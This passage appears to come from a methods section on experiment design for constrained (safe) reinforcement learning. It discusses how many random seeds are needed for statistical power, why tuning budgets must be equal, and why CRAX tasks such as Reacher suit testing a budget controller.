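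Five seeds are probably too few. If the standard deviation of returns between runs is about 2.4, as the CarGoal1 results suggest, ten seeds per version give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 3. Detecting a difference of 2 with the same probability would take about 23. Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their baselines with 20 seeds and measured how the 95 percent confidence interval narrowed as they added runs. Its half-width averaged 40 percent of the mean with three seeds and 22 percent with five. On two tasks, three runs happened to have similar results, which made the interval misleadingly narrow.

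All versions also need the same amount of tuning. In *CRAX*, changing one general PPO setting, the limit on how far each update can move the policy, raised the reward of three methods on a pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. An effect that large could easily hide a benefit from the budget controller or be mistaken for one. For a physical robot, the comparison should also count violations during the tuning runs, because a controller that prevents 1,000 violations in its final run is no improvement if finding its gains caused 5,000.

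The test needs a task on which PPO exceeds the cost limit without a constraint, but a constrained learner can meet it. On two of the easiest-level tasks in *CRAX*, PPO without a constraint stayed within the limit of 25, so those tasks could not show any benefit. Reacher, in which a simulated arm must reach a target without touching hazards, is a better candidate because Sauté PPO met the limit. Tomilin and colleagues report that PPO completes 500 million steps on this task in 13 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, running all five versions with ten seeds each would take about 11 hours.
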